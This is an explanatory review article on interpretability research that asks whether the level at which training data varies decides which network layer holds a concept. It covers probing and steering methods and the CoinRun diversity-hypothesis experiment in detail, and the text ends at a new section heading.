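# Does the Level at Which Training Data Varies Decide Which Layer of a Neural Network Holds a Concept?

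## What does it mean for a concept to live in a layer, and how is that measured?

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of computing steps called layers. Each layer takes in the previous layer's numbers and computes a new list of numbers, called its activations. Each position in that list is a neuron. A layer's depth is its place in the sequence. Layer 1 works on the raw input, and the last layer produces the output.

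A network that names the animal in a photograph receives the image as a grid of colour values. In a typical network of this kind, some neurons in the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, some in the middle layers respond to textures such as fur, and some near the end respond to heads or whole dogs. A language model, a network that predicts the next word of a text, receives pieces of words. Given the sentence "The bank raised its rates again", it starts with only the identity of each piece. In later layers, its activations may also reflect that "bank" is a noun, that it means a lender and not a riverbank, and that the passage is about monetary policy.

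A feature is a neuron, or a direction in a layer's activations, that responds to some property of the input. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, so a network can represent "fur" across forty neurons without devoting any one of them to it. A feature is clean if people can describe it and it responds consistently to one concept. Concepts differ in their level of abstraction, meaning their distance from the raw input. This level rises from edges to objects to plans, or from letters to words to topics. A concept's level is distinct from the depth of the layer that represents it, but more abstract concepts tend to be found in deeper layers, for reasons that are disputed.

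### Two claims about training data

Researchers found interpretable features mainly in one layer of a network that plays the video game CoinRun. In 2020 they proposed the diversity hypothesis to explain this. It holds that interpretable features arise at a level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. Diversity, or variation, means how many different values or combinations of a property the data contain.

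The wording of the hypothesis covers levels but not layers, so it can be interpreted as two different claims. The existence claim is that clean features of a given level form only because the training data varies at that level. The location claim is that the level at which the data varies decides the layer where clean features appear.

Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose someone trains two copies of the animal network, one on photographs in which the only dog is a single beagle, the other on photographs of dogs of two hundred breeds. If only the second copy develops a clean dog feature, the existence claim has passed a test. The location claim would still be false if that feature sat in layer 5 of every copy that has it, whatever the researcher varied, because layer 5 is the first whose neurons take in enough of the picture to cover a whole dog. If instead both copies develop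 a clean dog feature, in layer 4 of the beagle network and layer 6 of the other, then variation changed which layer holds the concept but was not needed for the concept to form.

The difference matters to auditors, who examine a model's activations for unwanted knowledge, aims or behaviour. If the existence claim holds, they can get a hint from the training data about which concepts will be readable at all. They could use the data to choose which layers to examine only if the location claim holds.

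### Ways of giving a concept an address

Researchers assign concepts to layers in four main ways, and the commonest is the linear probe. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio brought it to the study of image networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher collects inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not, runs them all through the finished network, and records the activations h_ℓ(x) that each input x produces at layer ℓ. The probe is then

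p(x) = σ(w · h_ℓ(x) + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight per neuron, b is a constant, and σ converts the weighted sum into p, the probability that the concept is present. The researcher adjusts only w and b and leaves the network unchanged. The probe's accuracy is the share of new inputs for which p falls on the correct side of one half. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer.

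The decoder is restricted to a weighted sum because information that a linear decoder can find is "explicit", meaning that a single downstream neuron could read it directly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) explain this in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, which discusses the same technique applied to brain recordings. They also warn that a decoder that only has to tell one particular cat picture from one particular dog picture would succeed even on signals from the retina, where the categories are entangled, because the pictures themselves differ. Showing that the signals separate cats from dogs requires testing the decoder on new cats and dogs.

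Another method measures sensitivity. The researcher changes one property of the input, for instance by dimming the light on the dog or swapping a word for a synonym, and computes how far the activations move:

s_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ(x′) − h_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖h_ℓ(x)‖,

where x′ is the altered input. A layer at which s_ℓ stays near zero is invariant to the change. On this approach the concept "dog" belongs to the layers whose activations no longer depend on lighting or pose but still differ between dogs and cats.

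Researchers can also study a neuron by searching a large collection of inputs for the ones that activate it most. David Bau and colleagues automated this in *Network Dissection* (2017) by matching single neurons against a library of labelled visual concepts. In two copies of the image network AlexNet, detectors of colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, and more detectors of objects and their parts appeared in the fifth. This method suits neurons that each respond to one clear feature, whereas a probe can find a concept even without such neurons, by combining the activity of hundreds that each respond to several unrelated things.

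Causal edits, finally, change the activations while the network is running. A researcher can delete a concept's direction from a layer, or add more of it (this is called steering), and see whether the output changes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use an infinitely small version of such an edit in their method TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. They train a linear probe for a concept such as "striped", take the direction v in which the probe's score rises, and compute

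S(x) = ∇g_k(h_ℓ(x)) · v,

where g_k is the part of the network that turns layer ℓ's activations into a score for class k. A positive value means that nudging the activations towards "striped" would raise the score for, say, "zebra". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control networks, ranks the claims these methods support from the weakest, "one can extract a correlated signal", to the strongest, "editing the signal steers the model". At the weak end, a probe can give correct answers by tracking something that only correlates with the concept. For example, if a red mug was the only target object in the training examples, a probe for the target's position may be tracking the mug.

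### One concept, three layers

The methods can give different results for the same concept in the same network. In an example with invented numbers, a six-layer classifier uses fur as evidence for the label "dog". A researcher trains a probe for fur at each layer, using a balanced set of photographs so that guessing scores 50%. The researcher then deletes the fur direction from one layer at a time and measures how many percentage points of accuracy the network loses on dogs.

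| Layer | Probe accuracy | Gain over previous layer (points) | Loss on dogs after the edit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | +6 (over guessing) | 1 |
| 2 | 63% | +7 | 3 |
| 3 | 82% | **+19** | 8 |
| 4 | 89% | +7 | **24** |
| 5 | 92% | +3 | 11 |
| 6 | **94%** | +2 | 2 |

Probe accuracy is highest at layer 6, the gain is largest at layer 3, and the edit has the most effect at layer 4, and all three results can be correct. Layer 3 does most of the computation that combines bits of texture into fur. Deleting fur there causes a drop of only 8 points, because layer 4 still receives the bits of texture and can rebuild much of what is missing. The rest of the network relies on fur at layer 4 to decide between a dog and a lizard. By layer 6 the network has already used that evidence in the score for "dog", so fur is still easy to read but barely affects the answer. If someone retrained this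 classifier on more varied fur and the probe still peaked at layer 6, that would therefore be very little evidence about the location claim, since the layer that computes fur and the layer that matters most for the verdict might both have moved.

In real models, too, the layer where a concept is easiest to read can differ from the layer where editing it has the most effect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotions in three models that accept text, sound and images. It measured how well a linear probe read the emotion at each layer, and how strongly adding the emotion's direction there changed the tone of the model's text. With layers counted from zero, the probe did best at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-Omni, its last layer, and the edit did best at layer 20. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the two peaks were at layers 25 and 15. In MiniCPM-o, the probe peaked earlier than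 the edit, at layer 10 rather than 19. Adding the "joy" direction at Qwen's layer 27 raised the probability of joy, as judged by a separate classifier, by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. The rise was 0.15 at layer 18, and 0.55 when the edit was spread over four layers.

Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold gap, but that figure compares four edited layers with one. Per layer, the gap is about sevenfold. The probing and steering curves are also moderately correlated (0.36 to 0.55), so a probe is still some guide to where edits work. In MiniCPM-o, a four-layer edit had no detectable effect, so its "best" layer for editing is a weak peak. Even so, the two curves peak at least seven layers apart in each of the three models, which is enough to matter for the location claim.

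Causal edits can mislead too. An edit that fails at one layer is poor evidence that the network does not use the concept there. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a language model at layer 9, where probes for all the paper's subject areas were close to their best accuracy. The steering changed the activations at that layer, but the change vanished within a few layers and the model's behaviour stayed the same. When the steering was applied at a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. The paper's explanation is that later layers undo the single-layer edit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the general problem as overdetermination: large networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, so cutting one changes nothing.

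### What the curves look like

Alain and Bengio found that the classes an image network is trained to recognize become steadily easier to separate with each layer, through to the last. They regarded this as an indirect consequence of training, which forces the last layer to separate the classes linearly. When separability rises this way, it peaks at the output whatever the data were like, so the peak doesn't show which layer holds the concept.

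Concepts outside the list of classes behave differently. Kim and colleagues' probes detected colour with high accuracy throughout the network, while their accuracy for objects and people rose in the higher layers. They treat these accuracies as a rough lower bound on where the network learns a concept. The bound is uninformative for colour, because colour is already present in the pixels and the network never discards it. TCAV scores, which measure a concept's influence on the classification, are more informative. The texture "striped" already influenced the "zebra" score in earlier layers, whereas a link between ping-pong balls and the race of the people pictured grew stronger towards the output.

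Probe accuracy for a concept can also fall in later layers. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) trained copies of ResNet-18, an image network whose layers fall into four main stages, on a tenth of the ImageNet photograph collection. They then probed for "snakes", a concept built from ImageNet's 17 snake classes, and for high-low frequency boundaries, where fine detail gives way to a smooth surface, as where fur meets a plain background. Accuracy for snakes kept rising with depth, while accuracy for the boundaries was highest in the middle of the network and fell after the third stage. They suggest that the network by then merges the boundaries into concepts closer to the class labels, and that accuracy for snakes keeps rising because the network was trained to identify snakes, among other classes.

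The evidence that the high-low concept fades is limited. Its test set had only 20 images, so each image changes accuracy by five percentage points, and the averages come from five networks. Other researchers had already found high-low frequency neurons in the middle layers of a different image network, which makes the shape of the curve easier to believe.

In the same study, Konz and colleagues removed up to 10,000 of the training images that had contributed most to a concept, retrained the networks, and probed the third stage again. The probe's accuracy did not change for either concept. This shows that neither concept depends on a small set of images, but it does not test the diversity hypothesis, because the remaining hundred thousand or so images still contained plenty of variation.

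### Why a high probe score can mislead

A high score shows that a layer contains information, but the network may not use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas define a pattern of activity as representing something only if it serves to convey that information to later stages that use it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted linear probes in language models to the directions through which a layer most affects later computation. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with the restricted probes worked substantially better, especially in early and middle layers. Ordinary probes had evidently been picking up directions that predict the concept well but have little effect on later computation.

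The choice of decoder also affects the layer at which a concept can be read. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied two decoders to Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers. The plain decoder feeds an intermediate layer's activations straight into the model's own output step. The stronger one first passes them through a small trained network. On prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the stronger decoder found the next item 91% of the time at layer 5. The plain one scored zero until layer 18 and reached 60% at layer 20. At layer 15, the stronger decoder succeeded on more than 70% of prompts in each of the five groups tested, but steering from the middle of the network had no effect.

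Billa concludes that the middle layers hold these concepts in a nonlinear form that the output step cannot yet use. Another possibility is that the decoder works out the next weekday from the words of the prompt. A capable enough decoder could do that at any layer from which the words are still recoverable, and the concept would then be located in the decoder rather than in the layer.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this suspicion. Their real task was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as tag 17. No network can have learned such an arbitrary scheme, so a probe that masters it has memorised it. They define

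selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The stronger probe was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate on the real tags, and it could have achieved nearly all of its accuracy on them by memorizing.

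Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo has two layers that take context into account. A linear probe for parts of speech is more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suspect that the first layer, being closer to the words, lets a probe identify the word and assign its usual tag. The reversal is less clear on their other task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, where the simplest probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2).

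Control tasks have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it the worst in the comparison by selectivity, although another test in the same paper had pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang assume that activations contribute nothing to predicting random tags. A fair objection is that the tags depend on the word's identity, which activations carry, so success on the control task comes partly from the network. Selectivity seems safest for comparing layers under the same simple probe.

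A simpler check is to run the probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word representations, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) found something similar in a network that designs molecules. Across 32,054 molecules, linear probes decoded chemical properties almost as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network. Yet only the trained network could produce good molecules that chemists can make, so training had achieved something the probes did not detect.

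Comparing a trained network with untrained copies can change which layers seem to hold a concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* probed BERT, an older language model, and 100 copies of it with random weights. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, every layer again beat guessing, but only the middle layers significantly beat the random copies. The layers that didn't beat the copies still contain the information, but much of it was already in the word representations and survives passing through random layers.

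Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, an October 2026 study, dispense with concepts and ask how much of what a layer takes in can still be reconstructed from what it puts out. They sample small patches X of a layer's input, fit a linear decoder that produces reconstructions X̂, and compute

R² = 1 − MSE(X, X̂) / Var(X),

the share of the input's variance that the decoder gets back (MSE is the average squared error). Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, R² started near 1.0 in most of the nine ImageNet networks in the study, and by the final such layer it had dropped to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4. The best predictor was how severely a layer has to compress what it receives. Stronger decoders kept recovering more from the layers that compress, so the figures are lower bounds.

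They then gave each layer random weights and repeated the measurement on the same patches. Compared with random weights, trained weights changed the average R² across layers by between −0.103 and +0.039, depending on the model. In 10 of 13 models the change was negative, so training had made the input slightly harder to recover. These differences are small compared with the fall of 0.6 or more with depth, but they don't show that architecture explains the whole curve. The patches in both conditions came from the trained layers further down, so the comparison isolates one layer's weights and leaves out the effect of training the earlier layers. That effect can be large. In the last layer of ResNet-18, R² was 0.93 after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in 10 classes, and 0.49 after training on CIFAR-100, which has 100. Averaged across all layers, the difference between the two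 versions was almost the same with random weights as with trained ones, so changing the training set affected the layers through their inputs.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for readable features in the raw dimensions of three language models and of untrained copies. None of 175 candidates reached the required score in the untrained copies of Qwen and Gemma, but 11 did in the untrained Mistral. An open-ended search found only one candidate across the three untrained copies, and it responded to unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". The choice of tool still matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active directions, found seemingly readable features in random networks. Probe accuracy is the wrong measure for the existence claim, since a probe can often read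 a concept from an untrained network.

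## Where did the idea come from, and what did the CoinRun experiment show?

The diversity hypothesis comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which examined what a network that plays the game CoinRun detects on the screen and how it uses that information. The network had learned by reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tried out actions and training made the ones that led to reward more likely. The researchers readily found readable features in only one layer, and that layer seemed to work at the same level of abstraction at which the game varies. The hypothesis generalises from this match.

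### The game and the network

CoinRun is a simple platform game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how well agents, the programs that play, handle levels they were not trained on. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a coin is at the far right. Between them are buzzsaws, moving enemies, boxes and lava pits. Touching a hazard ends the attempt, and only the coin gives a reward.

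A program builds each CoinRun level from a number called a seed. It picks a random difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles occur. There are 2³² seeds, so an agent can play a new level on every attempt. The artwork comes from a small fixed set, and the rules never change.

Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on few levels memorise them. One of their networks completed 99.4% of the 100 levels it had trained on, but only 66.6% of new ones. After training on 16,000 levels, a network of the same design completed 97.8% of new ones.

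Hilton and colleagues studied a network that receives one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time and has no memory of earlier images. The shades of two small squares in the top left corner show how fast the character is moving. From each image, the network computes probabilities for nine actions and a value estimate, which is roughly the probability that the agent will reach the coin, discounted slightly for delay. Training lasted about 2 billion timesteps.

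Its first five layers, leaving aside the pooling steps between them, are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the picture, and the outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. After every convolutional layer except 2a, a pooling step merges neighbouring positions and halves the resolution, so neurons in later layers cover more of the screen. The sizes of the filters imply these limits:

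| Layer | Channels | Largest area one neuron can cover (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 16 | 7 × 7 |
| 2a | 32 | 16 × 16 |
| **2b** | 32 | **24 × 24** |
| 3a | 32 | 42 × 42 |
| 4a | 32 | the whole screen |

Three further layers produce the outputs, and every neuron in them takes input from the whole of the previous layer. The readable features were in 2b, the third of the five convolutional layers.

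### How the researchers extracted features

Layer 2b produces 32 numbers at every position on its grid. To reduce them to a short list of features, Hilton and colleagues began by computing how much each activation contributed to the value estimate, with a method called integrated gradients. If A(x) stands for the layer's activations for picture x, and F for the rest of the network, the value estimate is V(x) = F(A(x)). The contributions are

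∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα ⊙ A(x),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In practice the researchers scaled the activations to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their actual size. They averaged the sensitivity of the value estimate to each activation over these ten steps, then multiplied the average by the activation. The contributions add up to approximately V(x) − F(0), the difference between the actual estimate and the one the network would produce if every activation in the layer were zero.

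Averaging the sensitivity matters when an effect levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an activation for coins raises the value estimate by 0.1 per unit up to 2 units and has no effect beyond that. At an activation of 4, a small change makes no difference, so multiplying the sensitivity at that point by the activation gives a contribution of 0. The average sensitivity between 0 and 4 is 0.05, and multiplying that by 4 gives 0.2, the amount the activation added to the estimate.

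The next step was non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). The researchers sampled a few thousand pictures from the agent's play and arranged the contributions in a table M, with one row for each position in each picture and one column for each of the 32 channels. NMF looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to the original:

M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a feature, defined by its weights on the 32 channels. W records how strongly each feature is present at each position. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so features can add but not cancel. Contributions can be negative, as when a buzzsaw lowers the estimate, so the researchers split M into its positive and negative parts and stacked them. Most of the resulting features put nearly all their weight on a single channel.

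Finally, they labelled each feature by looking at the pictures and positions where it was most active. When they asked for four features, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. They overlaid each feature on recordings of the game in its own colour, which let them trace some of the network's mistakes. In one case the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one timestep because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, had activated the coin feature.

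These features do not each correspond neatly to one object. The researchers also applied NMF directly to the activations to extract 16 features. Several of these are labeled as parts of objects, such as the left edge of a box or the right end of a platform. Four of the labels contain an "or", including one for the speed display or the left edge of the screen. Even the coin feature responds to the speed display when the character is running right at full speed.

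### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

Hilton and colleagues checked their labels with a causal edit. If v is the direction of the buzzsaw feature in layer 2b, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of any activation that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. They built P into the weights of the next layer, 3a, so that 3a could no longer receive the buzzsaw feature. They did the same for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by the cause of failure.

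| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | **12.76** | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | **4.69** | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, buzzsaws made invisible | **32.20** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made deaths by buzzsaw about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other deaths. The second edit was a little less precise, since collisions with enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. This may be because enemies can turn round.

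The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers left the network unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so the edit caused only about 39% of the extra failures that true blindness would cause. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. It has no connections that skip a layer, so the remaining information must also pass through 2b, but in directions that the researchers had not labelled as buzzsaws. Later layers may do part of the detecting. The edits are good evidence that the network uses 2b's object features, but Hilton and colleagues report no edits at other layers, so we can't tell from these results whether 2b matters more than its neighbours.

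### The hypothesis and the reasoning behind it

Hilton and colleagues based the diversity hypothesis on two observations. First, layer 2b locates objects, and CoinRun's generator randomises their placement. Second, they could identify no interpretable features unless the agent trained on many random game levels. The hypothesis is that interpretable features "tend to arise" at a level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level.

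Their argument for "only if" starts from the premise that people can describe a feature only if it is fairly general, like a coin detector that responds to coins in any surroundings. An agent that trains on a handful of levels can do just as well by memorising details, such as a patch of background that happens to mark where to jump, so training doesn't push the network to develop the general feature.

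They make the "if" claim less strictly. Diversity cannot guarantee a readable feature, because the feature must also be useful for the task. If enemies came in a thousand shades and all were equally deadly, the agent would not need to tell the shades apart. They claim only that the "if" direction holds very often in practice, because a lack of diversity usually stops a network from generalising.

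The hypothesis would also explain what the researchers saw in the other layers. CoinRun contains only a few visual patterns, and the network's low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised colour arrangements that pick out those patterns. The game's dynamics follow a few simple rules, and the high-level features seemed to be mixtures of object combinations that the researchers could not decipher. They found features with a clear meaning only in between, where the layout changes with every level.

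### Training on fewer levels

To test the idea, Hilton and colleagues trained a network on a fixed set of 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during each level, which suggests that the network had memorised how many timesteps remained. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant objects in the background.

They then trained two networks at each of seven settings, from 100 to 100,000 levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features from each network, without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature scored well if it responded consistently to the same objects and if its effect on the value estimate made sense. The researchers also tested each network on new levels. The table averages the two networks' completion rates and the four ratings at each setting.

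| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable | Lowest and highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 4% and 53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6% and 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10% and 21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 24% and 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 54% and 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | **84.7%** | 75% and 90% |
| 100,000 | **99.3%** | 83.8% | 70% and 96% |

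The ratings fall between 100 and 300 levels, barely change between 300 and 1,000, climb by 54 points between 1,000 and 10,000, and level off after 30,000. The early fall is probably noise. One researcher rated a network trained on 100 levels at 52.5%, while the other rated the same network at 8.75%. Without the higher rating, the average at 100 levels would be 9.2% and the fall would disappear.

The two researchers often disagreed like this, differing by 17 points on average when they scored the same network. Neither consistently gave higher scores. The overall rise in ratings was much larger than this difference. Every rating at 10,000 levels or more was higher than every rating at 3,000 or fewer, so random disagreement between raters cannot explain the rise.

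A bias shared by the raters could explain part of the result. Hilton and colleagues point out that the raters were not fully blind, because a smooth value-estimate curve suggests that a network has memorised its levels and therefore trained on few of them. They also stopped scoring once they thought the trend was clear, which introduces some selection bias. They call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

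The scoring rule also combines consistency and relevance in one score. A feature that responded reliably to one background object would have a consistent, describable meaning, but it would score lower because background objects should not affect the value estimate. Networks that memorise levels rely on such objects, so part of the link between readable features and success on new levels is built into the measure. The experiment cannot show how large that part is. Separate scores for consistency and relevance would have helped.

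Hilton and colleagues suggest that diversity produces readable features by making the network generalise. The figures fit this only roughly. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of new levels rose by 11 points while the average rating fell by almost 6. Between 10,000 and 30,000, completion rose by only 1.3 points and the rating by 17. There may be a threshold, with readable features appearing only once memorising has largely stopped helping, but two networks per setting are too few to establish its shape.

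Generalisation can also improve without adding training levels, which would allow a sharper test of what makes features readable. Cobbe and colleagues kept the training set at 500 levels and covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours, or replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones. Both changes improved performance on new levels. These agents should have more readable features than ordinary agents trained on the same 500 levels if generalisation is what makes features readable, but not if the variety of layouts matters in itself. Cobbe and colleagues did not examine their agents' features, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

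How much diversity is enough also depends on the network. With 1,000 training levels, one of Cobbe and colleagues' network designs completed 72.5% of new levels and another completed 84.8%. If the diversity needed for readable features depends on how well a network generalises, it presumably varies between designs too.

Despite these faults, the experiment supports the existence claim in this game. The drop from about 84% to 20% is large, the two networks at each setting give similar results, and memorised background features plausibly replace the clean ones.

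### More levels, but the same kind of variation

The CoinRun experiment did not test whether the level at which training data varies decides which layer holds a concept. Going from 100 game levels to 100,000 added layouts from the same generator, but hardly any new artwork and no new rules. The training data therefore varied at the same level of abstraction in every condition, only by different amounts.

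A game can have many levels but few values of a given property. In CoinRun, the coin lies at the far end of all 2³² levels, so training on more of them would not teach an agent to distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end. According to *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability research, when other researchers moved the coin, agents kept heading for its old position.

A test of the location claim would keep the amount of variation roughly constant and change its level. Someone could train one group of agents on varied graphics with fixed layouts, another on varied layouts with fixed graphics, and a third on varied rules, such as different gravity or enemy behaviour, with everything else fixed. In each case, the variation would have to matter for success. Raters who did not know which agent was which would score how readable the features are in all five convolutional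 layers. If the location claim is right, the layer with the most readable features should be earlier for varied graphics and later for varied rules. If the architecture determines the location, that layer should be the same for all three groups.

The ratings that Hilton and colleagues collected cannot replace this test, because they cover only features from layer 2b, in both the original and the retrained networks. The low scores at 100 levels therefore show that readable features had become rare in 2b. Any that formed in 2a or 3a instead would not have affected the scores. This also leaves a gap in the evidence for the existence claim, though a smaller one, because a network that succeeds by memorising has little use for general object detectors in any layer.

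The remaining evidence is the original match between 2b and the level generator, a single observation that depends on how one describes the game. CoinRun has only a few kinds of object, which recur in endless arrangements, so one could just as well say that the game is most diverse at the level of arrangements, a step above single objects. The hypothesis would then predict readable features for things like "a buzzsaw just beyond a gap", but Hilton and colleagues could not decipher the high-level features. They avoid the problem by describing the high level in terms of the game's rules, which are few. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the hypothesis provides no way to choose between them. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that a formal claim that CoinRun lacks diversity in its graphics or rules would require comparing it with some wider class of games.

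### Five layers or twelve

The article also contains direct evidence that architecture affects where features appear. Hilton and colleagues modified an existing design called IMPALA to make the network easier to interpret. They removed the connections that skip layers, altered the pooling and used fewer convolutional layers. Using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12 seemed to matter most. The object features were concentrated in layer 2b when there were 5, but were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable features when there were 12.

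The game was the same in both cases, so its variation cannot explain the difference. Readable features in a single layer prompted the hypothesis, but they appeared there partly because the network was designed that way. The comparison is informal, because Hilton and colleagues made several changes and give no ratings for the 12-layer version. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the data alone determine which layer holds a concept. It is compatible with a weaker claim, that the data determine which level of abstraction becomes readable and the architecture determines which layers, and how many, represent it.

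The area of the screen that a neuron covers also limits what it can detect. A neuron in layer 1a receives a patch of 7 by 7 pixels, so it could not detect a whole object wider than that, however much the training levels varied. Layer 2b is the last layer before the second pooling step, and its neurons cover a patch more than three times as wide. Object detectors might have ended up there because it is the first layer whose neurons cover enough of the screen and come after enough computation. Hilton and colleagues' data cannot distinguish this explanation from theirs, since both predict object features in the middle of the network.

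### The attempt to vary the graphics

Hilton and colleagues once tried to add variation at a different level. They had been using feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step until it activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. This often produces a recognisable texture or object when the network was trained on photographs, but for the CoinRun network it produced a featureless cloud of colour in every layer after the first.

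The hypothesis suggests that the visualisations were poor because CoinRun's graphics are too uniform. The researchers therefore retrained the network on a version of the game in which a program also generated the artwork for characters and objects. In other attempts, they added noise to the images, either independently for each pixel or in larger blotches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it. None of this noticeably improved the visualisations.

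They think this is because CoinRun doesn't require much visual perception. Even with generated artwork, an agent can get by with visual shortcuts, such as recognising a hazard from a small configuration of pixels. These shortcuts work on images from the game but behave unpredictably on the artificial images that feature visualisation produces.

Hilton and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis may need refining in two ways. First, a lack of low-level diversity seemed to spoil visualisations at every level of abstraction, not only the lowest. They suggest this could be because the technique has to work backwards through the early layers to reach the image. Second, they suggest judging diversity relative to what the task requires, so generated artwork would count for little if the agent can ignore most of it.

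The second refinement is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If variation counts only when the task requires the network to deal with it, a failed prediction can always be blamed on an undemanding task, unless researchers measure the task's demands beforehand. They could do that by checking whether agents trained on the old artwork fail on the new artwork. If the agents fail, the artwork matters for the task, and the hypothesis makes a definite prediction.

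The attempt is weak evidence for or against the location claim. The researchers judged whether the visualisations looked better, but did not report whether the generated artwork led to features in 1a or 2a that were readable by the method that had worked in 2b. This kind of visualisation can fail to show a clean feature that a network has, as it did with the coin and buzzsaw features in the original network.

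### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have directly replicated the CoinRun experiment or published a study that sets out to test the diversity hypothesis by name. *200 COP in MI* recommends the article as one of the two main attempts to reverse-engineer RL systems and proposes further work on CoinRun, but does not suggest testing the hypothesis. Pandey (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five kinds of agent in procedurally generated environments to see how different forms of motivation affect what the agents attend to, but did not vary the diversity of the levels.

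Part of the experiment could be replicated without training any networks, because Hilton and colleagues published the weights of those trained on different numbers of levels. New raters could score these networks again, under stricter blinding and in all five layers. Hilton and colleagues also released networks for all 16 games in the Procgen Benchmark, a collection of procedurally generated games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced. The games differ in what they randomise, so they would allow at least a rough comparison between levels of abstraction.

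Studies of other kinds of network come closer to the existence claim. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) varied the classification task and the data augmentation for image networks and scored how interpretable their neurons became. In language models, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) varied four properties of the training data: the number of examples (200 to 200,000), the size of the vocabulary (50 to 10,000), the number of distinct rules (2 or 10), and the share of words that always played the same role in a rule. It reports that diversity drives the emergence of attention heads (components that move information between words) that represent a word's role in the rule regardless of which word it is. The reasoning is similar to Hilton and colleagues', in that varied data should make shortcuts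 based on particular words less useful. Because the study varied several kinds of diversity separately, it can distinguish the effect of more examples from that of more varied examples, which the CoinRun experiment could not.

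## Why would variation at one level produce a concept at a matching depth?

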